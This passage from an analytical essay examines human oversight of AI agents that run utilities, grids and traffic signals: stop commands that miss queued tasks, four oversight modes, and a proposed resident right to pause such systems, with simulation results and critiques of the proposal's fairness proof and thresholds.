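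Stopping a program may not stop everything it has started. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (November 2026) makes this point in its title. For example, an AI agent might schedule a valve to open at 18:00. If an operator stops the agent at 17:50 but the order is already in another system's queue, the valve will still open. A drill that tests the stop command should therefore include checking the valve as well as the agent's on-screen status.

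Stopping the system can also be unsafe if it interrupts a sequence of actions. An agent that moves a grid from one layout to another in four switching steps might pass through a weaker layout after the second step. Stopping there could be worse than finishing or going back. Designers need to identify a safe state for each point in the sequence, much as a shield for traffic signals must allow for the clearance period before it ends a green light.

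### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the type of oversight to the task.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | set safety limits in advance | balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade |
| Human on the loop | supervise and intervene if necessary | predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Human in the loop | approve each important action | restoring service, changing the network's configuration |
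| Human in command | set goals, limits and rules for escalation | crises and disaster recovery |

If the person does nothing, software with a human on the loop carries on, while software with a human in the loop waits.

Sharma and Pursiainen then apply the modes to specific sectors, mostly to robots, drones and other machines that act physically. In energy, they recommend supervision or approval for inspection machines, and human command in large outages. For transport, they suggest supervision in routine operation and approval or command in emergencies. In water and digital infrastructure, they consider approval necessary when a decision affects safety or continuity of service, and in healthcare they make it the default.

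Letting one system switch between modes is sensible because the time available and the stakes change during the day. GridOptions fits the recommendation for network reconfiguration because operators approve every change. The Spanish blackout is evidence for fully automating responses that people are too slow to make.

However, the queue of Waymo cars waiting for confirmation in San Francisco is evidence against requiring approval in transport emergencies. An emergency makes each decision more serious, which is a reason to require approval, but it also multiplies the number of decisions. Setting rules in advance and reserving approval for a few cases would have worked better there. Sharma and Pursiainen's framework can accommodate this because they list response time and mental workload among the factors that should determine the mode. However, their sector table doesn't include the number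 of requests per person. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment comparing the modes.

### A right for residents to request a pause

In all four modes, the person with the power to intervene works for or with the organisation that runs the system. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes extending this power to city officials and a board with community representatives. Any resident could file a request, but only the people listed in the table could pause the software.

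| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | engineer on duty | immediate risk to safety or equipment | 4 hours |
| Municipal pause | designated city official | measured unfairness, poor access or poor service | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | standing board with community representatives | serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

A municipal pause or board hold requires evidence that a measure has crossed a limit the city adopted in advance. The main measure of unfairness is a ratio:

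D = (harm to a group ÷ its demand) / (harm to everyone else ÷ their demand)

If a group loses 6% of its electricity during a shortage and everyone else loses 3%, D is 2. Mushkani suggests acting when D reaches 1.2. Other suggested triggers are 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours, a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour, and a limit for service quality that varies by service. Operators can stop a system before they have all the evidence if immediate harm is plausible.

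The hazard limit would be hard to apply. It allows about one hazard every 14 months. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a system is below the limit, the city would need 30,000 hours of operation without a hazard, or nearly three and a half years. In practice it would have to rely on a model's prediction, which residents and the operator could dispute.

When paused, the system switches to a fallback state that engineers have already tested. Power cuts rotate among customers, with clinics and lifts exempt, and dispatch does not use machine learning. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24 °C. Traffic signals switch to fixed timings that give pedestrians a green light in every cycle. The operator must also publish a notice and a report on what happened.

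### What the simulations show

Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations with synthetic data: a day of power shortages, a community centre that lowers its heating while older visitors are still there, and a grid of 16 junctions.

| Simulation | Measure | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage | energy not supplied to protected customers | 49.7 MWh | 14.2 MWh |
| | energy not supplied to others | 26.8 MWh | 62.3 MWh |
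| Community centre | hours of discomfort | 2 | 0 |
| | energy used | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Traffic | average pedestrian wait | 102.8 s | 54.6 s |
| | average vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| | average error in the spacing of buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

In the power simulation, D fell from 5.61 to 0.69. The total shortage stayed the same, so the override moved 35.5 MWh of power cuts from customers with medical or accessibility needs to everyone else, whose losses more than doubled. That is probably the right choice, but the customers who lose more should be able to see that it was made.

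The traffic result is more clearly beneficial. Pedestrians saved about 48 seconds on average and vehicles lost 6, so total waiting falls if there is more than one pedestrian for every eight people in vehicles. The reported average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds is puzzling, though, unless it adds up several crossings. The fallback is supposed to limit a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds, so people who arrive at random should wait no more than 30 seconds on average.

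The original controllers may make the override look more valuable than it is in practice. The power-cut controller used a cost formula that disadvantaged protected customers, and the traffic controller aimed at throughput. A designer who knew about these harms could have built limits into the controller from the start, as with a shield, making an override unnecessary. A right to override would be most valuable for harms that the designers did not foresee. The simulations don't test this, because each includes a measure of the harm in question.

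Mushkani also offers a proof that unfairness stays below the limit for as long as the fallback is active, provided the fallback keeps the ratio below the limit at every step. The proof fails when the two groups use electricity at different times. Suppose protected customers need 30 MWh at night and 10 during the day, while everyone else needs 50 at night and 150 during the day. The fallback cuts both groups by 20% at night and by nothing during the day, so it never treats either group worse at any one time. But over the whole day, protected customers lose 6 of their 40 MWh, or 15%, and everyone else loses 10 of 200, or 5%. D is therefore 3, above the limit of 1.2. The guarantee holds if the groups' demand always stays in the same proportion. Otherwise, the fallback would have to track the running total.

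### Harmful and captured overrides

Mushkani mentions the risk of "perverse incentives or strategic overrides" only briefly, but it could determine whether such a system works. Well-organised residents of one street could request a pause because a signal plan sends traffic past their houses. If the city returns to the old plan, the traffic might go past a school in a district where fewer people have time to file requests.

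The evidence thresholds offer some protection, since residents of a street can't get a pause just by complaining loudly. But somebody has to choose which groups and places to measure, and an influential group can try to shape that choice, as can the operator, since it usually holds the data. A useful safeguard would be to calculate the same unfairness ratio for the fallback before adopting it, including for groups that filed no request.

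Chance can also trigger a pause when the system is fair. Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average of 20 random power cuts a week. In more than one week in four, the first group's count would be at least 1.2 times the second's. With an average of 1,000 cuts each, this would almost never happen. A city should therefore require a minimum amount of data as well as a minimum ratio before pausing a system, or it will often pause fair ones.

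Long holds create a different danger. If a flood strikes while a civic board is holding traffic signals on fixed timings, the control centre may need its adaptive software to clear an evacuation route. The engineer on duty should be able to lift the hold temporarily, with the same time limit and public report as an operator stop. The board would also need fresh evidence to renew a hold, since otherwise a 30-day hold could become permanent.

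The case for a resident's right is strongest for slow harms that operators have little reason to notice. Google's follow-up reports on signal timings measure drivers' stops, so engineers may not know that a pedestrian waits too long at a crossing every morning. A right to a prompt review would let the pedestrian tell them, at little risk. In a fast power grid failure, a resident's request would arrive long after the lines had disconnected.
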